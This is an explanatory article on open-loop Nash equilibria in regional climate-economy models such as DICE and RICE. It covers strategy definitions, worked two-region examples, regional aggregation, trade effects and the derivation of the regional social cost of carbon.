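# Open-loop Nash equilibria in multi-region climate-economy models

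## What an open-loop Nash equilibrium is in a climate-economy model

An open-loop Nash equilibrium is a set of complete plans, one for each player. All players fix their plans at the start, and no player could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. In climate economics the players are regions, and each plans how much to save and how far to cut its carbon emissions over a century or more. The emissions of all regions add to one stock of carbon in the atmosphere, which warms the planet and damages every region's economy. Economists use the equilibrium to estimate how far regions would cut emissions if each acted only in its own interest, and how much they would lose compared with full cooperation.

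### Models that join an economy to a climate

Economists compute these plans with an integrated assessment model, in which output causes emissions and warming reduces output. The best-known example is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus first built in 1992. DICE treats the world as one economy with one decision maker.

Cai (2025) describes the 2016 version in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*. Labour, capital and technology produce output, and output causes carbon dioxide emissions. Part of the carbon moves into the ocean, and the rest stays in the air and raises the temperature. The warming destroys a share of output. The model has six states, which are quantities that carry over from one five-year step to the next: the capital stock, the carbon in the atmosphere, upper ocean and deep ocean, and the temperatures of the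 air and the ocean.

The decision maker has two controls. One is how much output to consume, with the rest invested. The other is the emission control rate, the share of uncontrolled emissions removed, from 0 to 1. Investing and cutting emissions both reduce consumption now and allow more of it later. A solver searches for the path of the two controls that gives the highest welfare, which is the sum over time of the utility people get from consumption, with later utility counting for less.

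Some integrated assessment models are large simulations of the energy system. Cai explains that in these models the modeller supplies the climate policy and the climate does not affect the economy. A region in such a simulation has no incentive of its own to cut emissions, so modellers build climate games on DICE-type models.

RICE, the Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, splits the single economy of DICE into regions. Nordhaus and Yang (1996) introduced it in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, arguing that nations, not the United Nations, decide energy and environmental policy. Each region has its own population, technology, capital, cost of cutting emissions and damage from warming, but all regions share one climate. Damage can differ considerably by region. In the version Chen and Shi (2022) use in *How Cooperation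 and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies*, two degrees of warming costs Russia 0.46% of its gross output and India 1.55%.

The 1996 model had ten regions, which Nordhaus and Yang sometimes merged into six to reduce computation. The 2010 version had twelve, and RICE50+, a later related model, has fifty or more, according to Aleshina, Tol and Ignatovskaya (2026), in *Analysis of the economic and environmental impacts of climate change*.

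### Why a shared stock of carbon makes a game

The single decision maker in DICE pays for every emission cut and gets all of the benefit. A region in RICE pays the full cost of its own cut but benefits only from the damage avoided within its borders, because carbon emitted anywhere ends up in the same atmosphere. The amount a region wants to cut also depends on how much the others emit, so the regions are players in a game.

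A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Climate Change and Game Theory* (Wood, 2010) illustrates this with two countries, each of which either abates (cuts emissions) or pollutes. The first number in each pair is country 1's payoff.

| | Country 2 abates | Country 2 pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 abates** | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
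| **Country 1 pollutes** | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country 2 abates, country 1 gets 10 from abating and 11 from polluting. If country 2 pollutes, country 1 gets 0 from abating and 1 from polluting. Country 1 therefore pollutes in either case, and so does country 2, which faces the same payoffs. Each gets 1, although each would get 10 if both abated, and neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

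Wood extends the game to let each country choose how much to emit. Country $i$ gets a benefit $b(de_i - e_i^2/2)$ from its own emissions $e_i$ and suffers damage $(c/2)(e_1+e_2)^2$ from the total. If emissions did no damage, each country would emit $d$. In the Nash equilibrium each emits $bd/(b+2c)$, while the sum of the two payoffs is highest when each emits $bd/(b+4c)$, so self-interest produces some abatement but too little. Wood also derives each country's best response, the emissions that maximise its payoff given the other's emissions. When one country emits less, the other's best response is to emit more, because the first country's cut makes the next ton less harmful.

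The incentive to cut emissions weakens as more countries share the benefit, so a model that lumps many countries into one region can overstate it. One of Nordhaus and Yang's regions contained 38 medium-sized countries. In the noncooperative case, they assumed that its representative country counted only one thirty-eighth of the region's benefit from slower warming, so the region free-rode about as much as 38 separate governments would.

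They were less sure that the Nash assumption suits the largest players. It is reasonable for a small country like Chad, because hardly anyone responds to its climate policy. China or the United States would probably consider how its own policy changes the policies of others, and a plain Nash equilibrium leaves that out. Wood adds a more general caution that a country's decisions come out of a political process among citizens who disagree, and the models replace that process with one set of preferences.

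### Choosing a plan or choosing a rule

In a game that runs over many years, each player needs a strategy for the whole period, and the definition of a strategy depends on what the player can respond to as time passes. Chen and Shi give the definitions for RICE. Let $x(t)$ be all the states at time $t$ (every region's capital and the carbon and temperature variables), and let $x_0$ be their initial values.

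- An open-loop strategy is a path $u_i(t, x_0)$. Region $i$ looks at the initial state, settles its saving and emission cuts for every later date, and then carries them out. In Chen and Shi's version, with five-year steps over 600 years, this comes to about 240 numbers per region, all of them chosen in 2020.
- A feedback strategy is a rule $u_i(t, x(t))$. Region $i$ decides in advance how its action at each date will depend on the capital, carbon and temperature it then finds.

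Now write $U_i$ for the whole open-loop plan of region $i$, $U_{-i}$ for the plans of all the other regions, and $J_i$ for the welfare of region $i$ over the whole horizon. The starred plans form an open-loop Nash equilibrium if

$$J_i(x_0, U_i^*, U_{-i}^*) \ \ge\ J_i(x_0, U_i, U_{-i}^*)$$

for every region $i$ and every plan $U_i$ that it could choose. On the left, everyone follows the equilibrium plans. On the right, region $i$ alone switches to some other plan, for all dates at once if it likes, and the others carry on as before. The regions' payoffs depend on each other through the shared climate, so the condition has to hold for all of them together.

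A small example with two identical regions, North and South, and two periods illustrates the condition. In each period a region that emits $e$ gains $12e - e^2/2$. At the end each region suffers damage $T^2/8$, where $T$ is the total emitted by both regions over both periods. These are Wood's formulas with $b=1$, $d=12$ and $c=1/4$, extended to two periods. For now they leave out capital, discounting and natural removal of carbon from the air.

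An open-loop plan here is two numbers, one for each period. One more unit of emissions in either period brings a region $12 - e$ in benefit and causes it $T/4$ in damage. Both equal 6 when each region emits 6 in each period, which makes $T$ 24. If South emits 6 and 6, North gets a payoff of 36 from the same plan, compared with 30 from emitting 4 and 4, and −18 from making no cuts and emitting 12 and 12. No other plan gives North more than 36, and the same is true of South, so the two plans are an open-loop Nash equilibrium.

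A feedback strategy replaces the fixed second-period number with a rule. If the first period leaves a carbon stock $S$, the same balance of benefit and damage leads each region to emit $8 - S/6$ in the second. With both regions emitting 6 in the first period, $S$ is 12 and the rule also gives 6. If South had emitted 12 instead, the stock would be 18 and the rule would give 5, but the open-loop plan would still give 6. A region that expects its neighbour to follow such a rule also has a reason to emit more in the first period, so feedback equilibria generally have different emissions from open-loop ones.

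The distinction makes no difference in DICE, because with one decision maker and no surprises, the best plan and the best rule lead to the same path.

### What an open-loop plan assumes

Open-loop plans assume commitment. Engwerda (2012), in *Prospects of Tools from Differential Games in the Study of Macroeconomics*, describes players who submit their plans at the start to an authority that enforces them for the whole period. In Cai's interpretation, which is closer to climate diplomacy, regions enter an agreement and commit at that moment to a future path of emissions.

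No such authority exists for the climate, and governments do revise their targets. *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* (2019) prefers feedback strategies because an open-loop equilibrium is not robust to unexpected changes in the state of the system. That objection is serious for plans that run for a hundred years.

The main reason to use open-loop plans anyway is that they are easier to compute. Cai, Malik and Shin (2023), in *Dynamics of Global Emission Permit Prices and Regional Social Cost of Carbon*, concede that their open-loop equilibrium is less satisfactory than a feedback equilibrium, and choose it because their model has many states and some of its constraints bind only part of the time. The model has thirteen states, made up of twelve capital stocks and cumulative emissions. A feedback rule has to give an action for every combination of states, and even with only ten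 possible values for each state, that is ten trillion combinations, whereas an open-loop plan needs one number per control per year.

### The three runs that most studies compare

An equilibrium alone gives little information about how much cooperation is worth, so most studies follow Nordhaus and Yang in solving the same model three times.

In the no-policy run, or market solution, no region cuts emissions for the sake of the climate, though regions still suffer from the resulting warming. In the noncooperative run, each region chooses its own best emission cuts, taking the other regions' plans as given. The open-loop Nash equilibrium is the usual way to compute this. In the cooperative run, the regions choose their plans together to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. The choice of weights matters when some regions are much richer than others. Nordhaus and Yang call the noncooperative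 outcome "inefficient but realistic" and say that the cooperative one requires an unrealistic degree of cooperation. Cai treats the two as extremes between which actual policy may fall.

North and South, with equal weights, give these results:

| Run | Emissions per region in each period | Total carbon after two periods | Payoff of each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 12 | 48 | −144 |
| Noncooperative (open-loop Nash) | 6 | 24 | 36 |
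| Cooperative | 4 | 16 | 48 |

Regions can cut emissions even when they don't cooperate. North and South halve theirs out of self-interest alone, because each bears half of the damage it causes. A region that bears only a fiftieth of the damage it causes has much less reason to act, and its noncooperative emissions would be much closer to the no-policy level.

The table also shows why the cooperative plans are not self-enforcing. If South keeps to 4 and 4, North does best by emitting 6⅔ in each period, which raises its payoff from 48 to about 58.7 and lowers South's to about 23.1.

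### Where the approach came from

The mathematics comes from differential games, in which several players control one system that changes continuously over time. Rufus Isaacs published the first textbook on them in 1965, and many of the early problems were military, such as a missile chasing an aircraft. By the early 1990s economists were applying the theory to pollution. *Subgame consistent solution for a cooperative differential game of climate change control* cites Yeung (1992), Dockner and Long (1993) and Tahvonen (1994) among the noncooperative studies of the environment. Climate-economy models usually use time steps of one, five or ten years, but the definitions of open-loop and feedback strategies are the same.

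Nordhaus and Yang applied the idea to a model with data on actual countries, and described their study as "the first empirical application of noncooperative game theory to global environmental policy". Starting from an initial guess, they had each region in turn choose its best path of emission control rates while the other regions' paths stayed fixed, repeating this until no path changed. Different starting guesses led to the same result, which suggested to them that the equilibrium was unique.

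They also called this equilibrium time consistent and compared their method to backward induction, which solves a game from its last period to its first. Cai classes the 1996 solution as open-loop. That label fits the procedure better, since each region takes the others' whole paths as given, whereas backward induction would work out how they respond at each stage. The claim of time consistency still holds in the limited sense that, in an open-loop equilibrium, no region wants to change the rest of its plan as long as every region has followed its own so far. If North and South reach the second period with the planned carbon stock of 12, emitting 6 is still best for both. If a deviation has raised the stock to 18, it no longer is. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect only if the players' strategies remain best responses even after someone has deviated, and open-loop equilibria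 generally do not meet this condition.

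## Writing the world economy and climate as a game

North and South each needed only one line of algebra. Finding equilibrium plans for actual regions requires equations for how each region produces, what its emission cuts cost it, and how its carbon affects the others. Most studies take these equations from DICE and RICE with small changes. They differ more in how they group countries into players, what each player assumes the others will hold fixed, and whether the regions trade.

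### The economy of one region

The equations here follow Chen and Shi, who use the twelve regions of RICE and five-year steps. The subscript $i$ stands for a region and $t$ for a time step. Each region produces output with a Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Y_i(t)=A_i(t)\,K_i(t)^{\gamma}\,L_i(t)^{1-\gamma}$$

$Y_i$ is gross output per year, $K_i$ is the capital stock, $L_i$ is labour (in practice, population) and $A_i$ is the level of technology. The modeller sets the paths of $A_i$ and $L_i$ in advance, so capital is the only input a region can change. One percent more capital raises output by $\gamma$ percent, and Cai and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3.

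Output causes emissions:

$$E_i(t)=\sigma_i(t)\,[1-\mu_i(t)]\,Y_i(t)$$

The carbon intensity $\sigma_i$ is what the region would emit per dollar of output without climate policy. It falls over time on a path the modeller also sets in advance. The region chooses its emission control rate $\mu_i$. Chen and Shi add emissions from land use, which no region controls.

Cutting emissions uses up a share $\theta_{1,i}(t)\,\mu_i(t)^{\theta_2}$ of output. The exponent $\theta_2$ is above 1, so each further cut costs more than the last. Dividing the extra cost by the extra tons removed gives the marginal abatement cost:

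$$\mathrm{MAC}_i=\frac{\theta_{1,i}\,\theta_2\,\mu_i^{\theta_2-1}}{\sigma_i}$$

Apart from a conversion of units, Chen and Shi set $\theta_{1,i}=p_i\sigma_i/\theta_2$, where $p_i$ is the price of a backstop, a technology that could replace all carbon fuels. The marginal cost then simplifies to $p_i\,\mu_i^{\theta_2-1}$ and reaches the backstop price when the region removes all its emissions. With $\theta_2=2.6$, as in the 2016 version of DICE, a region that removes half its emissions pays about a third of the backstop price for the last ton. Chen and Shi set the 2020 backstop price at 701 dollars per ton in Russia, 1,051 in the United States and 1,635 in the European Union and Japan, and have it decline afterwards. The same carbon price therefore leads to a larger percentage cut in Russia than in Europe.

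Warming takes a second share of output, which depends on the air temperature $T^{AT}$ above its level in 1750:

$$D_i(t)=a_{1,i}\,T^{AT}(t)+a_{2,i}\,T^{AT}(t)^{a_{3,i}}$$

At two degrees of warming, the damage is 0.56% of output in the United States and 1.47% in Africa. This damage formula is a simplification, because damages in the 2011 version of RICE also depend on sea level and on the carbon in the air. Cai and colleagues divide output by $1+\pi_{1,i}T^{AT}+\pi_{2,i}(T^{AT})^2$ instead, so output can't turn negative at very high temperatures.

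Subtracting both shares gives net output $Q_i$, which the region divides between saving and consumption $C_i$ by choosing a saving rate $s_i$:

$$Q_i=(1-D_i)\,(1-\theta_{1,i}\mu_i^{\theta_2})\,Y_i,\qquad C_i=(1-s_i)\,Q_i$$

$$K_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)^5K_i(t)+5\,s_i(t)\,Q_i(t)$$

Capital depreciates at the yearly rate $\delta$, and the two factors of five convert yearly flows to five-year flows. Cai and colleagues calculate the abatement cost as a share of gross output, not of output after damage. The difference is small, amounting to 0.02% of output if damage takes 2% and abatement 1%. The notation in Chen and Shi's paper could confuse a reader who wants to program the model from it. They call one symbol the abatement cost fraction although it is the share of output left after the cost, and their condensed welfare formula swaps the two controls.

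A region wants the highest discounted utility from consumption per person, weighted by population:

$$J_i=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\frac{L_i(t)}{(1+\rho)^{5t}}\cdot\frac{[C_i(t)/L_i(t)]^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha}$$

$H$ is the last step, a few centuries ahead in most models. $\alpha$ sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At 1.45, the value Cai and colleagues use, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The rate $\rho$ discounts later utility. Nordhaus and Yang set it to 3% a year, so utility a century away counts for about 5% as much as utility today. With the discount factor of Cai and colleagues, 0.985 a year, it counts for about 22% as much. Since most of the damage from a ton of carbon comes late, $\rho$ has a large effect on how much a region cuts its emissions out of self-interest.

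### Two ways to model the shared climate

The economic equations contain only one thing that other regions can influence, the temperature. Modellers compute it in one of two ways.

Chen and Shi use the older way, with three stores of carbon and two temperatures. Emissions from all regions enter the air, and carbon then moves slowly between the air ($M^{AT}$), the upper ocean together with plants and soils ($M^{UP}$), and the deep ocean ($M^{LO}$). For the air,

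$$M^{AT}(t+1)=\zeta_{11}M^{AT}(t)+\zeta_{12}M^{UP}(t)+\xi_1\sum_i E_i(t)$$

and the other two stores have similar equations without the emissions term. Carbon in the air traps heat, an effect called radiative forcing:

$$F(t)=\eta\,\log_2\frac{M^{AT}(t)}{M^{AT}_{1750}}+F^{EX}(t)$$

Each doubling of the carbon in the air adds the same amount $\eta$, so later tons trap less heat than earlier ones. $F^{EX}$ stands for the other greenhouse gases, whose path the modeller sets. The forcing warms the air, which exchanges heat with the deep ocean, whose temperature is $T^{LO}$:

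$$T^{AT}(t+1)=\phi_{11}T^{AT}(t)+\phi_{12}T^{LO}(t)+\xi_2F(t),\qquad T^{LO}(t+1)=\phi_{21}T^{AT}(t)+\phi_{22}T^{LO}(t)$$

The 1996 version of RICE is simpler, with a single stock of excess carbon that decays at a constant rate, followed by the same kind of two-temperature block.

The newer way needs two short equations. Warming is proportional to all the carbon that people have ever emitted, $\mathcal{E}$:

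$$T^{AT}(t)=\zeta\,\mathcal{E}(t),\qquad \mathcal{E}(t+1)=\mathcal{E}(t)+\sum_i E_i(t)$$

Cai and colleagues set $\zeta$ to 0.0021 degrees per billion tons of carbon. A thousand billion tons therefore cause 2.1 degrees of warming, and the 1.2 degrees at which their model starts in 2020 correspond to about 570 billion tons. The rule works because two slow processes roughly cancel after a pulse of emissions. The ocean keeps warming, which raises the air temperature, but it also keeps absorbing carbon, which lowers it.

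The second block is attractive for a game because it replaces five climate states with one. It also makes a region's incentive easy to see, because a ton adds the same warming regardless of who emits it or when. In the reservoir block, the warming from a ton arrives with a delay, and a region that discounts the future gives delayed damage less weight. Cai and colleagues checked their rule against four standard pathways of future emissions and found a close match. They also cite a 2021 comparison by Dietz and colleagues in which the choice of block made little difference to the economic results of DICE. Both blocks remain in use, even within one model family. RICE50+ has a three-layer carbon cycle in *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* and a linear link between cumulative emissions and temperature in *Global sensitivity analysis of integrated assessment models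 with multivariate outputs*.

With either block, the regions affect each other only through total emissions. Some modellers add other links, such as research in one region that makes abatement cheaper in another.

### Which countries count as one player

Modellers usually lack the data and computing power to treat every country as a separate player, so they merge countries into regions. Merging hides free-riding among countries in the same region.

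Nordhaus and Yang wanted their ten regions to behave like the full game of about 200 countries. They treated the United States, Japan, China, the European Union and the former Soviet Union as single decision makers, and likewise India. They sorted the rest into groups of 2, 11, 38 and 137 countries, so that the members of a group would gain about equally from slower warming. For the group of 38, the objective in the noncooperative run was

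$$N(E_9)=\frac{B(E_9)}{38}-C(E_9)$$

where $B$ is the whole group's benefit and $C$ its cost. The cost stays undivided because a member that removes one more ton pays for all of it.

The correction matters because the groups are large emitters. In 1990 the 38 countries together emitted 1,212 million tons of carbon, second only to the United States, and the four multi-country groups emitted about 41% of the world total. If Nordhaus and Yang had made each group a single player, they would have given it the incentives of one country as large as the whole group.

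Treating the members as identical is a rough approximation. The group of 38 includes Nigeria and Slovenia, and Nigeria emitted twenty times as much. Their gross domestic products were much closer, at 35 and 17 billion dollars, and damage in RICE is a share of output, so their incentives differ less than their emissions do.

For example, suppose South is divided into two identical countries, each with half of South's benefit from emitting and half of its damage. One more unit of emissions now causes $T/8$ of damage to the country that emits it instead of $T/4$, where $T$ is again total carbon. Solving the conditions for North and these two countries together gives the right-hand column.

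| | South is one country | South is two countries |
|---|---|---|
| North's emissions per period | 6 | 5.14 |
| South's emissions per period | 6 | 8.57 |
| Total carbon | 24 | 27.4 |
| North's payoff | 36 | 2.9 |
| South's payoff, both countries together | 36 | 38.2 |

Leaving South as one player and halving its damage term gives the same emissions as dividing it, and Nordhaus and Yang use this shortcut. South as a whole gains a little from being divided, because it then emits more and North responds by emitting less.

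North itself is unchanged in this example, yet it cuts its emissions by a further 14% and loses most of its payoff. Results for a large country in a climate game can therefore depend on how the modeller divides up the rest of the world. Yang (2022), in *The Model Dimensionality and Its Impacts on the Strategic and Policy Outcomes*, tested this in RICE2020, a recent version of the model. He followed the United States and China through three regional breakdowns and compared several solutions, including the noncooperative (Cournot-Nash) equilibrium and the Lindahl equilibrium, a cooperative outcome in which each region contributes to the common good according to what it gains from it. Only some of the results for the two countries changed with the breakdown. Yang concluded that the number of regions may itself affect the strategic interaction, and warned against carelessly comparing results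 from different integrated assessment models.

In theory, the number of players can greatly affect total abatement. *The Carbon Abatement Game* (Hambel, Kraft and Schwartz, 2018) splits a world economy into more and more identical countries, assuming that a given amount of global abatement never gets cheaper as the number of countries grows. Total abatement shrinks towards zero, although the global social cost of carbon, the damage one more ton does to all countries together, stays the same. A high social cost of carbon therefore need not go with deep cuts when countries don't cooperate, as it does in a cooperative model.

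Chen and Shi, and Cai and colleagues, use twelve regions and do not divide any benefits. Africa and Latin America are single players in their games, so the noncooperative cuts for such regions are probably too deep. Cai and colleagues built their regions from data on 152 countries, which improves the description of the economies, but their game still has only twelve decision makers. The RICE50+ study of persistent inequality has 57 regions, the finest division for which its modellers could get data, especially abatement cost curves. Using more regions reduces the problem but does not remove it, and it makes the equilibrium harder to compute.

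### What a region holds fixed about the others

The plans held fixed in an open-loop equilibrium can list either control rates or emissions, and the two choices give different games.

In Chen and Shi's game, each region takes the other regions' saving and emission control rates as given. If it emits more, the planet warms and the other regions lose some net output. They invest the same share of a smaller amount, so they have less capital and less gross output, and with unchanged control rates they emit less. Their lower emissions offset a little of the extra carbon. Cai and colleagues instead hold fixed the other regions' emissions and the price of the emission permits that regions trade. The other regions still lose output but emit as planned, so they must be controlling a smaller share of their emissions than before.

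Suppose again that North and South each plan to emit 6 in both periods. Suppose also that each unit of carbon emitted in the first period shrinks South's economy enough to lower its uncontrolled emissions in the second by 0.1, and that South's control rate is one half. If North emits one more unit in the first period, it gains 6 before damage. If South's emissions are fixed, total carbon rises by 1 and North's damage by 6, so North has no reason to change its plan. If South's control rate is fixed instead, South emits 0.05 less, total carbon rises by 0.95, and North's damage rises by 5.7. North then does better by emitting more, so the original plans are no longer an equilibrium.

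The figure of 0.1 exaggerates the effect to make it visible. Emissions in these models depend on gross output, before damage, so warming lowers them only by slowing the growth of capital. Chen and Shi's damage figure for India at two degrees is 1.55%. With $\gamma=0.3$ and a constant saving rate, lasting damage of that size eventually lowers gross output and emissions by about 0.7%. The two games should have nearly the same equilibrium with damage functions this mild, and steeper functions would make the equilibria differ more.

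Nordhaus and Yang define the equilibrium in control rates, but when their algorithm optimises one region, it also holds the other regions' resulting emissions fixed. The resulting plans are best responses to emission paths, so the first RICE equilibrium is the same kind as that of Cai and colleagues.

Each region's problem is much smaller when it takes the other regions' emissions as given than when it takes their rates as given. With emissions given, a region tracks only its own capital and the climate, which are two states in the model of Cai and colleagues. With rates given, it also has to work out what happens to every other economy, which means 17 states in Chen and Shi's model.

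Actual climate pledges support modeling a region's choice as either an emissions quantity or a control rate. In the Paris Agreement targets that Cai and colleagues collected, most countries promise a percentage cut in emissions against a stated baseline, which is close to committing to a quantity. China, Chile, Malaysia, Singapore and Tunisia promise to lower their carbon intensity, which works much like a fixed control rate, since emissions per dollar equal $\sigma_i(1-\mu_i)$ and total emissions still follow output.

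### Closed economies, trade and capital flows

In Chen and Shi's model, each region consumes and invests only what it produces, and in Cai and colleagues' model, only permit payments cross borders. These restrictions mean the modeller does not have to solve for world prices or decide whether a large region would try to influence them. They also rule out carbon leakage, in which carbon-intensive production moves to places with weaker climate policy, and leave each region with no economic stake in damage abroad.

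Nordhaus and Yang did include trade and capital flows. A region in their model can consume and invest more than it produces by importing, but the deficit reduces its net foreign assets, which must return to zero in the last period. Without further limits, their solution produced extremely large capital flows between regions, a common result in models that optimise over time. They therefore capped each region's current account deficit and net foreign debt at 10% of output, and its exports at 100% of output. They justify the caps by citing observed limits on borrowing and investors' preference for their own country, but admit that the caps may move the solution away from a true market equilibrium. The caps made virtually no difference to their climate results, which suggests that the closed-economy models lose little by leaving out capital flows.

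Trade in goods may matter more. In the model of Hambel and colleagues each country makes its own product, and its people spend fixed shares of their consumption on the products of all countries. Exports equal imports at every moment, and warming slows the growth of each country's capital. Let $\beta^n_k$ be the weight of country $k$'s product in country $n$'s consumption and $\xi_k$ the sensitivity of country $k$ to warming. The regional social cost of carbon, the damage one more ton does to country $n$ alone, is then the sum of a part that a closed economy would also have and a part that comes from trade, with

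$$\frac{\mathrm{SCC}^{\text{trade}}_n}{\mathrm{SCC}^{\text{closed}}_n}=\frac{\sum_{k\neq n}\beta^n_k\,\xi_k}{\beta^n_n\,\xi_n}$$

If a country puts 80% of the weight on its own product and its trading partners are as vulnerable as it is, trade raises the social cost of carbon by a quarter. If the partners are twice as vulnerable, trade raises it by half. With five regions calibrated to data from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, Hambel and colleagues attribute 22.5% of the global social cost of carbon to trade.

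The social cost is higher in an open economy partly because damage abroad makes imports scarcer. But the formula gives a higher cost even when damage is the same everywhere, because Hambel and colleagues measure the cost in units of the country's own capital. An open economy sends part of its product abroad, so an extra unit of its capital adds less to its own welfare, and more units are needed to make up for the same climate damage. Abatement also reduces an open economy's welfare less than a closed economy's, because customers abroad bear some of the lost output through higher prices. The open economy therefore cuts emissions more.

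These results depend on the fixed spending shares. If people could easily switch to goods from less damaged countries, exposure through trade would be smaller. The equilibrium is a feedback equilibrium, but the same strategies also form an open-loop equilibrium as long as countries' plans are stated as rates. This is because each country's abatement depends on the date and not on the state of the world, and its consumption is a constant share of output.

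*The social cost of carbon in a non-cooperative world* (2021), which replaced the working paper, finds that each country's optimal carbon tax is proportional to its gross domestic product and has a domestic part and a foreign part that comes from trade. It also finds that trade can change total carbon emissions.

Hambel and colleagues also let a country pay for abatement elsewhere by giving up some of its imports. If the recipient is free to adjust its own plan, it abates as much as before and uses the transfer to cover part of the cost, so the payment has no effect on the climate. Global abatement rises only if the recipient can commit to maintaining its own spending and adding the transfer to it. The initial social cost of carbon is the same with and without transfers.

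## What each region's best plan requires

With the other regions' emissions fixed, each region solves an ordinary optimisation problem, choosing how much to invest and how much carbon to remove in every period. Its best plan satisfies two conditions. The cost of removing the last ton of carbon equals the damage that ton would have done within the region. The return on new capital, less a charge for the carbon emissions it causes, makes up for the consumption the region gives up to buy it. In an open-loop equilibrium, both conditions hold for every region at once.

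Eyckmans and Tulkens (1999), in *Simulating with RICE Coalitionally Stable Burden Sharing Agreements*, derive both conditions for a version of RICE without trade. In the notation used so far, region $i$ chooses consumption $C_i$, investment $I_i$ and its control rate $\mu_i$ to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\frac{U_i(C_i(t))}{(1+\rho)^t}+w_i(K_i(H+1))$$

where $w_i$ is the value of the capital left over at the end. Three constraints apply in every period:

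$$Y_i(t)=C_i(t)+I_i(t)+\Phi_i(\mu_i(t))+\Delta_i(T^{AT}(t))$$

$$K_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)K_i(t)+I_i(t)$$

$$M(t+1)=(1-\delta_M)M(t)+\beta\Big[\sigma_i(t)(1-\mu_i(t))Y_i(t)+\sum_{j\neq i}\bar E_j(t)\Big]$$

$\Phi_i$ is the cost of abatement and $\Delta_i$ is the damage from warming. Both are amounts of money rather than shares of output, which keeps the algebra short. $M$ is the stock of carbon in the atmosphere, $\beta$ is the fraction of emissions that stays there, and $\delta_M$ is the fraction of the stock that natural processes remove each period. Temperature rises with the stock, $T^{AT}=G(M)$. The bar marks the other regions' emissions, which region $i$ takes as given. If it expected the other regions to react, its optimality conditions would have one more term.

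### Putting a price on capital and carbon

Capital and carbon each have a shadow price, the change in the region's welfare when the stock rises by one unit. Let $\lambda_i(t)$ be the shadow price of capital. Along the best plan a dollar must be worth the same whether the region consumes it or invests it, so

$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac{U_i'(C_i(t))}{(1+\rho)^t}$$

More carbon lowers welfare. Let $\nu_i(t)$ be the size of the loss from one more ton in the air at the start of the next period. Then

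$$\nu_i(t-1)=\lambda_i(t)\,G'(M(t))\,\Delta_i'(T^{AT}(t))+(1-\delta_M)\,\nu_i(t)$$

The first term is the harm the ton does in period $t$. The ton adds $G'$ degrees, each degree costs the region $\Delta_i'$ dollars, and each dollar is worth $\lambda_i$. The second term is the later harm from the part of the ton that remains.

After the last period, $\nu_i$ is zero because the objective puts no value on the carbon that remains. Regions therefore stop cutting emissions as the end approaches, so modellers run their models well beyond the years they want to study.

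### How far to cut emissions

Suppose the region removes one more ton. This costs the marginal abatement cost, $\mathrm{MAC}_i$, which lowers welfare by $\lambda_i\,\mathrm{MAC}_i$. A fraction $\beta$ of the ton would have stayed in the air, so the region avoids a loss of $\beta\nu_i$. It should keep cutting while the loss it avoids is larger than the cost. At the best plan the two are equal:

$$\mathrm{MAC}_i(t)=\frac{\Phi_i'(\mu_i(t))}{\sigma_i(t)Y_i(t)}=\frac{\beta\,\nu_i(t)}{\lambda_i(t)}=\mathrm{SCC}_i(t)$$

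The right-hand side is the regional social cost of carbon. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ converts a welfare loss into dollars. Cai and colleagues define this cost the same way, as the rate at which a region would trade capital for lower cumulative emissions.

The equality holds only when the control rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. A region that already removes all its emissions may have a social cost above the backstop price, because it has nothing left to remove. When $\theta_2$ is above 1, the first ton costs almost nothing to remove, so any region that loses from warming cuts at least a little. The control rate stays at zero only in a region that gains from warming. Russia gains from warming in Cai and colleagues' results, where its social cost reaches −88 dollars per ton of carbon by 2100, but it still cuts emissions because their model also has emission caps and a permit market.

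Apart from the small difference between output before and after damage, Chen and Shi's cost function gives an explicit control rate:

$$\mu_i=\left(\frac{\mathrm{SCC}_i}{p_i}\right)^{1/(\theta_2-1)}$$

With $\theta_2=2.6$, a region removes 5.6% of its emissions if its social cost is a hundredth of the backstop price $p_i$, and 24% if its social cost is a tenth of that price. Doubling the social cost raises the control rate by about 54%, until the rate reaches 1.

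A low control rate can therefore come from expensive abatement or from small damage. In Eyckmans and Tulkens's open-loop equilibrium, Japan and the former Soviet Union have the lowest control rates, Japan because abatement is costly there and the former Soviet Union because its estimated damage is small. The rest of the world cuts most because its abatement is cheap and its damage is high. This result is partly due to their treating the rest of the world as a single player.

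Marginal abatement costs also differ between regions, because each region abates until its marginal cost equals its own social cost. Moving some abatement from a region with a high marginal cost to one with a low marginal cost would give the same total cut for less money, but no region gains by changing its abatement alone.

The condition describes the emissions cuts a government wants, but firms make most of the decisions to burn fuel. A firm that pays a tax $\tau_i$ on each ton cuts emissions until its marginal cost equals the tax, so the government gets the cuts it wants by setting $\tau_i=\mathrm{SCC}_i$. Nordhaus and Yang therefore report their results as carbon taxes, but they tell readers to interpret them as marginal costs whether a country uses taxes, regulations or permits. If firms must also buy permits at a price $m$, the tax only has to cover the difference between the marginal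 cost and $m$. In Cai and colleagues' results for the United States in 2050, the marginal abatement cost is 1,081 dollars per ton of carbon, which is the sum of the permit price (845) and the regional social cost (236).

### What makes up the regional social cost of carbon

Solving the equation for $\nu_i$ backwards from the last period gives the social cost as a sum over all later periods $s$:

$$\mathrm{SCC}_i(t)=\sum_{s=t+1}^{H}\beta(1-\delta_M)^{s-t-1}\;G'(M(s))\;\Delta_i'(T^{AT}(s))\;\frac{\lambda_i(s)}{\lambda_i(t)}$$

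Each term is a product of four factors:

- $\beta(1-\delta_M)^{s-t-1}$ is the part of the ton still in the air in period $s$. If half of it stays at first and 1% of the remainder disappears each year, 0.31 tons are left after fifty years.
- $G'(M(s))$ is the warming that one more ton causes. It gets smaller as carbon builds up in the air.
- $\Delta_i'(T^{AT}(s))$ is what one more degree costs region $i$. A cooperative planner would add up this factor over all regions.
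- $\lambda_i(s)/\lambda_i(t)$ is the discount factor, which converts a dollar of damage in period $s$ into dollars of period $t$.

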